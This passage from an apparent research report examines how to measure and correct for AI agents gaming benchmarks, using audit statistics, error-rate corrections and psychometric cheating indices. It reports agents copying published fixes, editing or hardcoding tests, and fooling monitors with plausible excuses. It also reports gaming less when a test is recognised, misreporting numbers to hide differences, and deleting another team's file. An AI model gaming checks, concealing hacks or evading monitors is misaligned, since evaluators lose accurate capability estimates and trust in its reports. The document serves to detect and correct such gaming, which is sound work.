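Different models can also behave similarly when a task gives them the same opportunity. Shao and colleagues audited attempts at Frontier Science, a set of research problems whose solutions are in published papers. They judged the score misleading in 65.0% of passing attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.7% of those by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Usually the agent had found the source paper and copied the solution. Across all the benchmarks they audited, the rate ranged from zero on five benchmarks to 67.0% on Frontier Science. Some of these rates can't be generalized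 to the whole benchmark, because the researchers selected suspicious attempts to audit for five of the benchmarks.

An evaluator therefore can't use the gaming rate from one suite to correct a score on another. Even within a suite, an average rate can be misleading. If a time-horizon suite combined tasks like those in RE-Bench and HCAST, the average might be low while the gaming was concentrated in the long tasks, where it can distort the estimate most.

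### Choices that change the result

*Auditing all attempts or only passes.* Scale AI audits only passes, which saves effort and is enough to count H and G, but misses agents that try to game and fail. For example, AISI's impossible task would not appear in such an audit because the model's attempt to cheat failed. An evaluator needs the failed attempts to measure how often an agent tries to game and to set the upper limit of the range. Cursor audited all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. Its auditor found that the agent had looked up the published fix in 57% of them and searched the code's history for it in 9%.

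*Hiding the outcome from the judge.* Cursor did not tell its auditor whether an attempt had passed. This guards against the judge treating a pass as a sign of good work, or a surprising pass as a sign of cheating. It only works if the audit includes failed attempts, because a judge given only passes can infer the outcome. Scale AI gives its primary judge the grader's output, which helps the judge decide whether an exploit affected the grade. An audit can get both benefits by first having a judge describe what the agent did without the outcome, then checking whether those actions affected the score.

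NIST's definition of cheating doesn't depend on what the model understood, but Scale AI counts a pass as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent acted knowingly. GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on only 2% of its tasks but unearned passes on 30%. Sol's violation rate was about 35 times as high as GPT-5.1 Codex's, but its rate of unearned passes was a little over twice as high. Intent matters for judging how an agent is inclined to behave. An estimate of honest capability depends on whether the agent did the work, so an evaluator should set aside unearned passes even when there is no sign of intent.

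*Deciding doubtful cases.* Scale AI and Sediqin and colleagues both give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Sediqin and colleagues say they would rather miss a case of cheating than accuse an honest agent. This is cautious when making accusations, but when estimating capability, missed gaming can push the lower limit of the range too high. An evaluator who wants a safe lower limit should therefore count doubtful passes as gamed, even if they would not publicly call them cheating.

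### What a low rate can mean

Cawley's report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat draws on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety and security company Gray Swan launched at the beginning of December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. The seven lowest reward-hacking rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The figures below for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

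| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates measure how often agents cheat in scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so they can't replace an audit of the passes behind a benchmark score. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly. In one example, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

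A low rate may mean that the agent games less, but it may also reflect a small sample. Scale AI found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on 96 tasks, but with zero cases in n tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.8% here. If the evaluator has closed the usual exploits, even an agent with a strong tendency to game will have a low rate.

Another possibility is that the agent recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts in a test environment designed to tempt agents to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when a sentence added to the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.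 If an agent stops gaming because it recognises a benchmark, its benchmark score is not inflated by gaming, but the low gaming rate is a misleading guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

Undetected gaming is worse for the estimate, because the score stays inflated while the reported rate of gaming falls. Some of the flags that peralice's graders raised on Fable 5.2's attempts looked mistaken at first, because the agent's account of its work seemed honest. But the agent had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid a material difference in how the solution worked. Training can encourage this concealment. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. A low reported rate is therefore weaker evidence if the auditor's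 judge resembles a monitor that the developer used in training.

Evaluators can depend less on judges by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a set of command-line tasks. But an agent may leave planted exploits alone and still use unplanted ones. For example, Fable 5.2 cheated in close to 0% of attempts in most of the environments that peralice had designed to tempt it, yet it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary benchmark task.

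## Correcting for audits that miss or misjudge gaming

An audit mistakenly flags some honest passes and clears some gamed ones. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the audit's count of gamed passes with a formula from medical screening, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The sensitivity of an audit is the share of gamed passes that it flags. Its specificity is the share of honest passes that it leaves unflagged. Let g be the true share of passes that are gamed and f the share that the audit flags. The flags consist of gamed passes the audit catches and honest passes it wrongly accuses, so

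f = sensitivity × g + (1 − specificity) × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives

g = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose an agent passes 70% of its attempts, and an audit with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of those passes. The estimated share of passes that were gamed is g = (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.25/0.75, or 33.3%. The other two-thirds are honest, so the agent passes 46.7% of its attempts honestly. Subtracting the flagged passes without correcting for audit errors would give 49%. With 900 passes, for example, 300 would be gamed, and the audit would catch 240 of them and miss 60. It would also flag 30 of the 600 honest passes, for a total of 270 flags, or 30% of all passes.

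If the same audit flags only 6% of another agent's passes, then g = 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%. Out of 750 passes, the audit flags 45, of which eight are gamed and 37 are false alarms. When gaming is rare, there are so many honest passes that even a small false-alarm rate makes most of the flags wrong.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for an audit that makes no errors and 0 for one that flags gamed and honest passes equally often. When it is 0, the flags carry no information and the formula would divide by zero. The formula can also give impossible answers. If this audit flagged 4% of passes, g would be negative, because false alarms alone should produce about 5%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a result means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. In a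 small sample, it can also happen by chance.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into g. If n is the number of audited passes, and the evaluator measured sensitivity on m₁ gamed passes and specificity on m₀ honest ones, the variance of g is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + g² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − g)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

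With n = 1,000, m₁ = 50 and m₀ = 100, the 33.3% in the first example has a 95% margin of about 7.3 percentage points. Auditing ten times as many passes would reduce the margin only to 6.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the error rate estimates. In the second example the margin is 6 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish the 1.3% from zero.

The same problem appears in a medical survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Edwards and colleagues' corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. The simple interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed is also known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *How to Correctly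 Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary observations to each sample, which keeps a small sample without errors from looking perfect.

### Error rates from hand labels

To measure an audit's error rates, evaluators usually have people label a sample of passes and compare the audit's verdicts with theirs. In Scale AI's check of 39 attempts, two researchers agreed on 34, or 87%, about whether the pass was legitimate or unearned. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.25. It is defined as

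kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Luo and colleagues report that the same researcher was harsher in every disagreement. Combined with their other figures, this implies that both researchers called 33 attempts unearned and one legitimate, and that they disagreed on five. The harsher researcher therefore called 38 of the 39 attempts unearned, and the other called 33 unearned. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 83% of the time. The researchers agreed 87% of the time, which is only a quarter of the way from 83% to full agreement.

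The bigger problem for the correction is the lack of honest passes. By the same reasoning, 30 of the 31 attempts that the judges and both researchers labeled identically were unearned passes, and one was an honest pass. The judges caught all 30 unearned passes, which suggests a sensitivity of at least 88% for clear cases. They also cleared the one honest pass, but a single case is compatible with a specificity anywhere from 3% to 100%.

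Errors in the labels also distort the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that an evaluator who treats human labels as the truth actually measures how often the judge agrees with the labeller. One of Scale AI's two researchers would have called 97% of the sample unearned and the other 85%, so the judges' measured error rates would depend on whose labels the evaluator used.

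### Error rates from tasks built to reveal gaming

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by designing tasks that make gaming easier to recognise. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with some of the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could game a problem by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the tests. The researchers compared three detectors: tests hidden from the agent, a check for changes to the test files, and language-model judges that read the submitted code. A person reviewed every submission that at least one detector flagged.

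Hidden tests were an imperfect check for gaming. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were gamed and three were heuristics that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones. The file check also raised false alarms, because Google's Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly.

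The judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 did better, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 16.7%. But the sample contained only 12 gamed submissions, of which the judge missed two, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 55% to 95%. Even that may be optimistic, because people only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) obtained far more examples in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no agent can pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3, and told agents to follow the instructions, so any pass was gamed. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with tests that contradicted each other.

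Two Claude models reviewed the passing transcripts for gaming. On short contest problems, they caught 86–89% of it. On SWE-bench, where the agent works across many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some agents fooled the monitor with a plausible excuse. In one case, the agent was supposed to stop some database code from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The agent changed the code to satisfy the test and justified the change as backward compatibility, which the monitor accepted.

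ImpossibleBench doesn't measure specificity cleanly. Zhong and colleagues also ran the monitors on ordinary versions of the tasks, but most of the flagged attempts they checked by hand there were real gaming, so the flag rate is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The benchmark's sensitivity figures also leave out answer lookups, the kind of gaming that dominated Cursor's audit. An agent that copies the published fix will fail an impossible task, because the correct fix contradicts the altered tests.

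In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents build models that make predictions from tables of data. They can do the work honestly, but a shortcut gives a better score. In one task, rows from the same source, such as a user, appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. This gain disappears on a hidden test that contains only new users. In another task, the labels are coin flips, so an agent that keeps scoring well above 50% on the public test must have fitted its answers to that test.

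Two judges classified an average of 57.1% of 1,258 attempts by seven agents as gamed. They agreed on 93.6% of attempts (kappa 0.87), but kappa fell to 0.52 on the coin-flip task because they differed on how large a gain could be luck. Agreement between the judges does not prove that they are right. People also labelled 25 difficult attempts, and each judge matched the human label on only 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these attempts, but five of their shared verdicts contradicted the human label.

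Prasad and colleagues found much larger gaps between public and hidden scores in the attempts the judges flagged. This doesn't independently validate the judges, because they had seen the hidden scores. An evaluator could instead withhold the hidden scores from a judge and use the gap to test its verdicts.

### When error rates do not carry over

Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction is valid only if the judge's measured error rates also hold for the new data. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compare their GPT-5 judge with METR's detection of gaming, which had the same miss rate of 16.7% but a higher false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If an audit flags 6% of passes, the corrected estimate of the share that were gamed is 6.1% with EvilGenie's error rates and 1.8% with METR's.

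Differences in sensitivity matter more when gaming is common. Consider an audit that has a specificity of 0.95 and flags 30% of passes. If its sensitivity is 0.88, as on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, the estimated share of passes that were gamed is 30%. If its sensitivity is 0.50, the top of Sonnet 4's range on SWE-bench, the estimate is 56%. For an agent that passes 70% of its attempts, honest passes would be 49% of all attempts in the first case and 31% in the second.

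Error rates can also differ between models on the same tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points lower (95% interval 19 to 49) after a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models. The correction made the comparison worse because it divides any mismatch in the error rates by J.

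Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. Even when the difference is small, a shared correction can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly level. The judge in this experiment graded answers rather than looking for gaming, but the algebra is the same. If a new agent hides its gaming better than the agent used to measure the audit's sensitivity, the correction will count some of its gamed passes as honest.

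Task difficulty causes a similar error within a single suite. Suppose a judge catches 90% of gaming on short tasks but only 50% on long ones, where the transcripts are longer and the exploits subtler. An agent has 200 passes on long tasks, half of them gamed. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge flags 55. An evaluator who uses the sensitivity from short tasks will estimate that 53 passes are gamed and 147 are honest, when only 100 are honest. Since a strong agent's time horizon depends mostly on long tasks, this error could inflate it considerably even if the overall gaming rate looks about right.

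*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes correcting a judge's verdicts only where the labelled examples cover the agent and tasks being evaluated, and reporting a range otherwise. Its protocol has not yet been tried on real agent evaluations.

### Labelling some of the agent's own passes

The safest way to avoid borrowed error rates is to hand-label a random sample of the passes being scored. Flagged passes are often a small minority, so it helps to sample them separately from the unflagged ones (stratified sampling). In the example with 900 passes, the audit flagged 270 and cleared 630. If people check 90 of the flagged passes and find 80 gamed, and check 105 of the unflagged ones and find 10 gamed, the estimated number of gamed passes is 270 × 80/90 + 630 × 10/105 = 300, which is correct. Repeating this within each band of task length would also deal with errors that depend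 on difficulty.

The sample of unflagged attempts needs to be large. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, checked 50 flagged attempts and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged attempts and found no gaming. But finding none in 50 is compatible with a gaming rate of up to 7% among unflagged attempts. If an audit with these results flagged 6% of all attempts, the true gaming rate could be from about 6% to 12%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the false alarm rate. Thaman also warns that the benchmark's automatic rules may not catch new exploits by future models.

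Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the judge's verdicts on all passes with hand labels on a random sample. It starts from the share of passes that the judge flags and corrects it by the average error found in the sample. Suppose the judge flags 30% of all passes. In a random sample of 200, it flags 60, but people find that 67 were gamed. The judge's rate is 3.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the estimate becomes 33.5%. PPI++, a refinement, weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are.

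*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled sample is random and both it and the judge-only sample are large. The table applies the paper's formulas to the running example, in which a third of passes are gamed. People label 200 passes that the judge has also assessed, and the judge alone assesses another 1,000.

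| Method | 95% margin for the gamed share |
|---|---|
| The 200 hand labels alone | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 200 | ±6.6 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is no better than ignoring the judge, but it can use labels from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid if gaming is more common in the labelled set than among the passes being scored, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI can be biased then, because the judge's average error changes with the share of gamed passes. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the agent's own passes should therefore prefer PPI, and one who has to borrow labels should use Rogan–Gladen with a range of plausible error rates.

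### Combining detectors without hand labels

In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that it is possible to estimate error rates without knowing the truth for any case. Their method is a latent class model, which treats the true status of each case as hidden and infers it from the pattern of test results. It needs two tests applied to two populations in which the condition is not equally common. If p is the share with the condition in one population, the chance that both tests are positive there is

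sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × p + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − p)

Similar formulas give the chances of the other three combinations. Because the four chances add up to one, each population supplies three independent numbers, so two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share with the condition in each population. With three tests, one population is enough, according to the criterion in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

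For agents, the tests could be a language-model judge and a program that checks file access, and the populations could be passes from two task suites. The model assumes that each detector has the same error rates in both suites, which ImpossibleBench's results make doubtful. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a pass is gamed, one detector's verdict doesn't help predict the other's.

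Two language models reading the same transcript are unlikely to meet that condition, because an excuse that fools one may well fool the other. In the extreme case, two judges miss the same gamed passes and wrongly flag the same honest ones. Because they always agree, their estimated error rates are zero, and the estimated share of gamed passes equals the share they flagged. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

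Asking one judge several times doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted 79% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many verdicts from such a judge would accept nearly all wrong answers.

Veterinary researchers face the same difficulty. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* combines four tests for an infection of sheep and goats. Two of the tests detect antibodies, so the analysis adds terms that allow their errors to be correlated with each other, but it treats those errors as independent of errors in the tests that detect the bacterium itself. An evaluator could pair a transcript judge with a detector that uses different evidence, such as hidden tests, though these can't catch an agent that copied the published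 fix.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that if the detectors' errors may be correlated in any way, their verdicts alone can't determine the true share of gamed passes, and outside evidence about the error rates can only narrow it to a range. Suppose hand labels show that sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.9 and specificity is between 0.90 and 0.99. If the audit flags 30% of passes, the gamed share is between 25% and 49%. For the agent that passes 70% of its attempts, honest passes then make up between 36% and 53% of all attempts, instead of a single figure of 46.7%.

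## Person-fit indices: spotting improbable patterns of right and wrong answers

A transcript shows how an agent reached its answer, but exam bodies often have only a record of which questions each person got right and wrong. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, have therefore looked for signs of cheating in the answers themselves. A student who fails the easy items and passes the hard ones may have an ordinary total, but that pattern is improbable for someone working honestly. One possible explanation is item preknowledge, or having seen some questions or answers before the test.

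A person-fit index measures how unlikely a test-taker's pattern of passes and fails is, given their estimated ability. The simplest indices only check how closely the pattern follows the order of difficulty, with passes on the easier items and fails on the harder ones.

### Guttman errors, U3 and HT

Suppose a test has five items, ordered from easiest to hardest, and we write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A student who passes only the three easiest items (11100) gets the same score of 3 as one who passes only the three hardest (00111).

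A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the student fails the easier one and passes the harder one. With items ordered from easiest to hardest and 1 marking a pass, the pattern 11100 has no Guttman errors, while 00111 has six, because both failed items are easier than all three passed items. A student who passes r of n items can make at most r(n − r) Guttman errors, so dividing the count by this maximum puts students with different totals on the same scale from 0 to 1.

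This count treats all errors alike, whether the two items are almost equally hard or far apart. U3, an index introduced by Henk van der Flier, takes the size of the gap into account. Let π be the share of test-takers who pass an item, and let W be the sum of ln(π/(1 − π)) over the items that the student passed. Then

U3 = (W_max − W) / (W_max − W_min)

W_max is the value of W for a student who passed the same number of items but only the easiest ones, and W_min is the value for one who passed only the hardest. U3 is therefore 0 for 11100 and 1 for 00111. If the shares of students who pass the five items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the patterns 11001 and 10110 each have two Guttman errors, but U3 is 0.31 for the first and 0.39 for the second. The second is higher because it includes a larger reversal, in which the student missed an item that 80% pass and passed one that only 20% pass.

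HT, which Klaas Sijtsma proposed, compares a student's answers with everyone else's. For student n, it is

HT = Σ cov(xₙ, xₘ) / Σ cov_max(xₙ, xₘ)

Both sums run over all the other students m. The covariance in the numerator is positive when the two students tend to pass the same items, and the denominator contains the largest covariance possible given their totals. If the only other students have the patterns 11000 and 11110, HT is 1 for 11100 and −1.14 for 00111. Linacre explains in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* that random answers give a value close to zero.

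### lz: how likely the pattern is

Guttman errors, U3 and HT are nonparametric, meaning they do not need a model of how ability affects the chance of passing. Parametric indices start from the chances of passing that an IRT model predicts. One of the most widely used is lz, which Fritz Drasgow, Michael Levine and Esther Williams introduced in 1985. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

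If pᵢ is the student's chance of passing item i, and xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σ [xᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

A low value of l is not suspicious in itself, because l also depends on how many items there are and how predictable the answers should be. The index therefore compares l with the value we would expect from an honest student of the same ability:

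E = Σ [pᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Changing a fail to a pass on item i changes l by ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), and the variance of a single pass or fail is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of l is therefore

V = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))]²

Subtracting the expected value and dividing by the standard deviation gives

lz = (l − E) / √V

Suppose a student's chances of passing the five items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Then E is −2.34 and the standard deviation is 1.22.

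| Pattern | Score | Probability of the pattern | l | lz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 3 | 0.2592 | −1.35 | 0.82 |
| 00111 | 3 | 0.0002 | −8.52 | −5.07 |

Large negative values of lz indicate an improbable pattern. Analysts usually assume that lz follows a standard normal distribution for honest students, which would put 5% of them below −1.645 and 1% below −2.326.

With few items, this assumption is poor. In the example, lz cannot rise above 0.82 but can fall to −5.07, so its distribution has a long tail on the suspicious side. Under a normal distribution, a value that low would have a probability of about one in five million. The true probability is one in 2,500, because 00011 and 00111 both give this lz and each has a probability of 0.0002. On a short test, a strict cut-off can therefore flag more honest students than intended.

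### Estimating ability from the same answers

The example assumed that we knew the student's ability. In practice, the analyst estimates it from the same answers used to compute the index, by finding an ability that makes those answers likely. The pattern then looks more ordinary than it would with the true ability, and lz varies less than a standard normal variable. This has the opposite effect to the long tail and makes lz miss more cheating. Tom Snijders proved in 2001 that adding items does not solve the problem, and derived a corrected index, lz*.

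The correction is easiest to see in the Rasch model, an IRT model in which all items have the same discrimination. We can rewrite the numerator of lz as a weighted sum of the differences between actual and expected results:

l − E = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) wᵢ, where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability makes the expected score equal to the actual score, so the differences xᵢ − pᵢ must add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every weight therefore leaves the numerator unchanged. But the usual formula for the variance ignores this constraint and comes out too large. Snijders's correction subtracts the average weight c, in which each item counts in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and then calculates the variance:

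lz* = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) wᵢ / √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(wᵢ − c)²]

Other models and ability estimates need extra terms, which Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, set out.

Suppose a student passes four of five items and fails only the easiest. At the student's estimated ability, the chances of passing each item are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, which add up to the score of 4. Snijders's correction halves the standard deviation from 1.18 to 0.59, so lz is −1.55 and lz* is −3.13. In a standard normal distribution, values this low have probabilities of 6% and 0.09%. The exact probability is 3.8%, the share of honest students with a score of 4 who would fail the easiest item. So lz understates how unusual the pattern is, while lz* overstates it because the correction adjusts the mean and variance but not the long tail.

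Gorney and colleagues combine Snijders's correction with earlier corrections for the tail. The version they recommend for strict cut-offs gives −2.08 here, a tail probability of 1.9%, which is closer to the exact figure. In their simulations, it kept the false-alarm rate close to the intended level without exceeding it. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) presents an alternative to Snijders's method.

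### Which index works best

In *Comparing the Aberrant Response Detection Performance of Thirty-Six Person-Fit Statistics* (2003), George Karabatsos tested 36 indices on simulated exams with 17, 33 or 65 items. In each exam, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the simulated students answered abnormally in one of five ways: cheating, guessing luckily, answering carelessly, answering at random, or responding "creatively", which means failing easy items by reading too much into them. These conditions gave 60 combinations.

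Karabatsos scored each index by its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the index rates a randomly chosen misbehaving student as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. HT did best, and U3 was among the runners-up. Karabatsos suggested treating students with an HT below 0.22 as suspicious, but Linacre thinks the cut-off may have to come from a small simulation for each data set.

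Later simulations also favoured HT. *Adjusted Rasch Person Fit Statistics* found it substantially better than four parametric indices on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10. In *Detection of invalid test scores*, Tendeiro and Meijer (2014) compared the simpler nonparametric indices, and HT again did well.

The size of HT's advantage is disputed. *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?* (Sinharay, 2017) revisited Karabatsos's 60 combinations. According to the code published with the article, Educational Testing Service's *Person_fit_analysis* (2017), Karabatsos's way of combining the results was inappropriate, and the code replaces it with a method from meta-analysis. On real test data, neither HT nor lz* was clearly better.

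All these indices work less well when many people cheat, because cheating distorts the standard of comparison. If a third of the class has seen a hard item, its pass rate rises and passing it looks less surprising. Meijer found in 1996 that ZU3, a standardised form of U3, lost power as the number of misfitting students in the sample increased. Removing the most suspicious patterns and recalculating the index, several times if necessary, can restore some of that power. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* applies a similar idea to lz, iterating to estimate each person's ability more accurately.

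### How much cheating the indices catch

Gorney and colleagues simulated students who had seen the hardest sixth or third of the items and passed each one with a probability of 0.9. Person-fit indices should catch these students easily, because passes on the hardest items are the most improbable. The table shows the share of these students that each index caught, with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of honest students.

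| Leaked items | Test length | lz | lz* | lz* with the recommended tail correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest sixth | 12 items | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Hardest sixth | 36 items | 16% | 28% | 24% |
| Hardest sixth | 72 items | 36% | 55% | 52% |
| Hardest third | 12 items | 11% | 23% | 16% |
| Hardest third | 36 items | 32% | 57% | 52% |
| Hardest third | 72 items | 49% | 80% | 78% |

On a 12-item test with the cut-off set at 1%, even the best of these indices missed more than three-quarters of the cheaters. With a 5% cut-off, lz* caught 24% of them when a sixth of the items had leaked and 44% when a third had.

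Results on a real exam were worse. Gorney and colleagues analysed a professional licensing exam with 170 scored items, taken by 1,644 people. After a statistical analysis and an investigation, the testing programme had concluded that 61 items were compromised and 48 people had probably cheated. At the 1% cut-off, lz* flagged 13 of the 48 (27%). It also flagged 12% of the other candidates, about 190 people. If all of them had answered as the model predicts, it would be expected to flag only about 16.

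Some of the 190 may have been cheats the investigation missed, and others may have answered unusually for different reasons. But if the investigation's verdicts were correct, only about one in 16 flagged candidates had cheated. The sensitivity was 0.27 and the specificity 0.88, so Youden's J was 0.15. Loosening the cut-off to 5% caught four more of the 48 cheats and flagged about 130 more of the other candidates. Gorney and colleagues say that other methods may be more suitable for detecting a specific problem such as preknowledge.

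### Cheating that leaves no unusual pattern

A student who has seen nearly every answer passes nearly every item, so their pattern looks like a very able student's. If they pass all five items (11111), the pattern contains no Guttman errors, and U3 is undefined because there is only one way to pass all five. Person-fit indices detect inconsistency, so they work best when someone cheats on part of a test and does the rest honestly.

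Detection also depends on which items a student cheats on. Seeing the answers to easy items hardly changes the pattern of a student who would have passed most of them anyway. On hard items, an able student who cheats is harder to catch than a weak one, because the passes are less surprising. Meijer and Sijtsma's *Methodology Review* lists ability, test length and the type of misfit among the factors that determine how often an index detects a problem.

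Honest students can also have unusual patterns. Someone who learned a subject on the job may know an advanced topic well but have gaps in the basics, and a student who recently changed schools may have covered the topics in a different order. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* notes that unexpected passes by weak students could come from special knowledge or lucky guesses, while unexpected failures by strong students could come from carelessness or misunderstanding. In the US national assessment data it discusses, careless errors or incomplete answers caused misfit in far more students than lucky guesses did. An exam body therefore cannot identify which students cheated from an index that flags all of these patterns.

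Some indices rise more for one odd answer than for a block of them. Outfit, which is common in Rasch analyses, averages (xᵢ − pᵢ)²/[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] over the items and should be about 1 for an honest student. Winsteps' *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics* gives an outfit of 3.8 for a student who passes the easier items, fails the harder ones and then passes the very hardest, perhaps by a lucky guess. A student who fails four items of middling difficulty and passes the next four harder ones, as someone with special knowledge might, has an outfit of only 0.9. Preknowledge of the four harder items would produce the same pattern and be just as hard to detect.

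A parametric index can also raise false alarms if the IRT model is wrong. For example, if a mathematics test contains long word problems, a strong mathematician who reads slowly may fail items that a single-ability model predicts they will pass. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found in simulations that using the wrong model can greatly increase the false-alarm rate at some ability levels, even when the overall rate looks acceptable.

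### Estimating ability after a flag

Once an index has flagged a student, an analyst can drop the student from the data, remove the suspect items, or re-estimate the student's ability, giving less weight to surprising answers.

Dropping the student is reasonable when the aim is to estimate item difficulties or a group's average, and it makes little difference if few students are flagged. According to *Diagnosing Person Misfit*, removing misfitting students barely changed the conclusions of the national assessment. But if weak students cheat more often than strong ones, the remaining students are stronger than the whole group, so the estimated average is too high. Dropping honest students with unusual patterns can also bias the results. Dropping a student also leaves no estimate of what that student can do.

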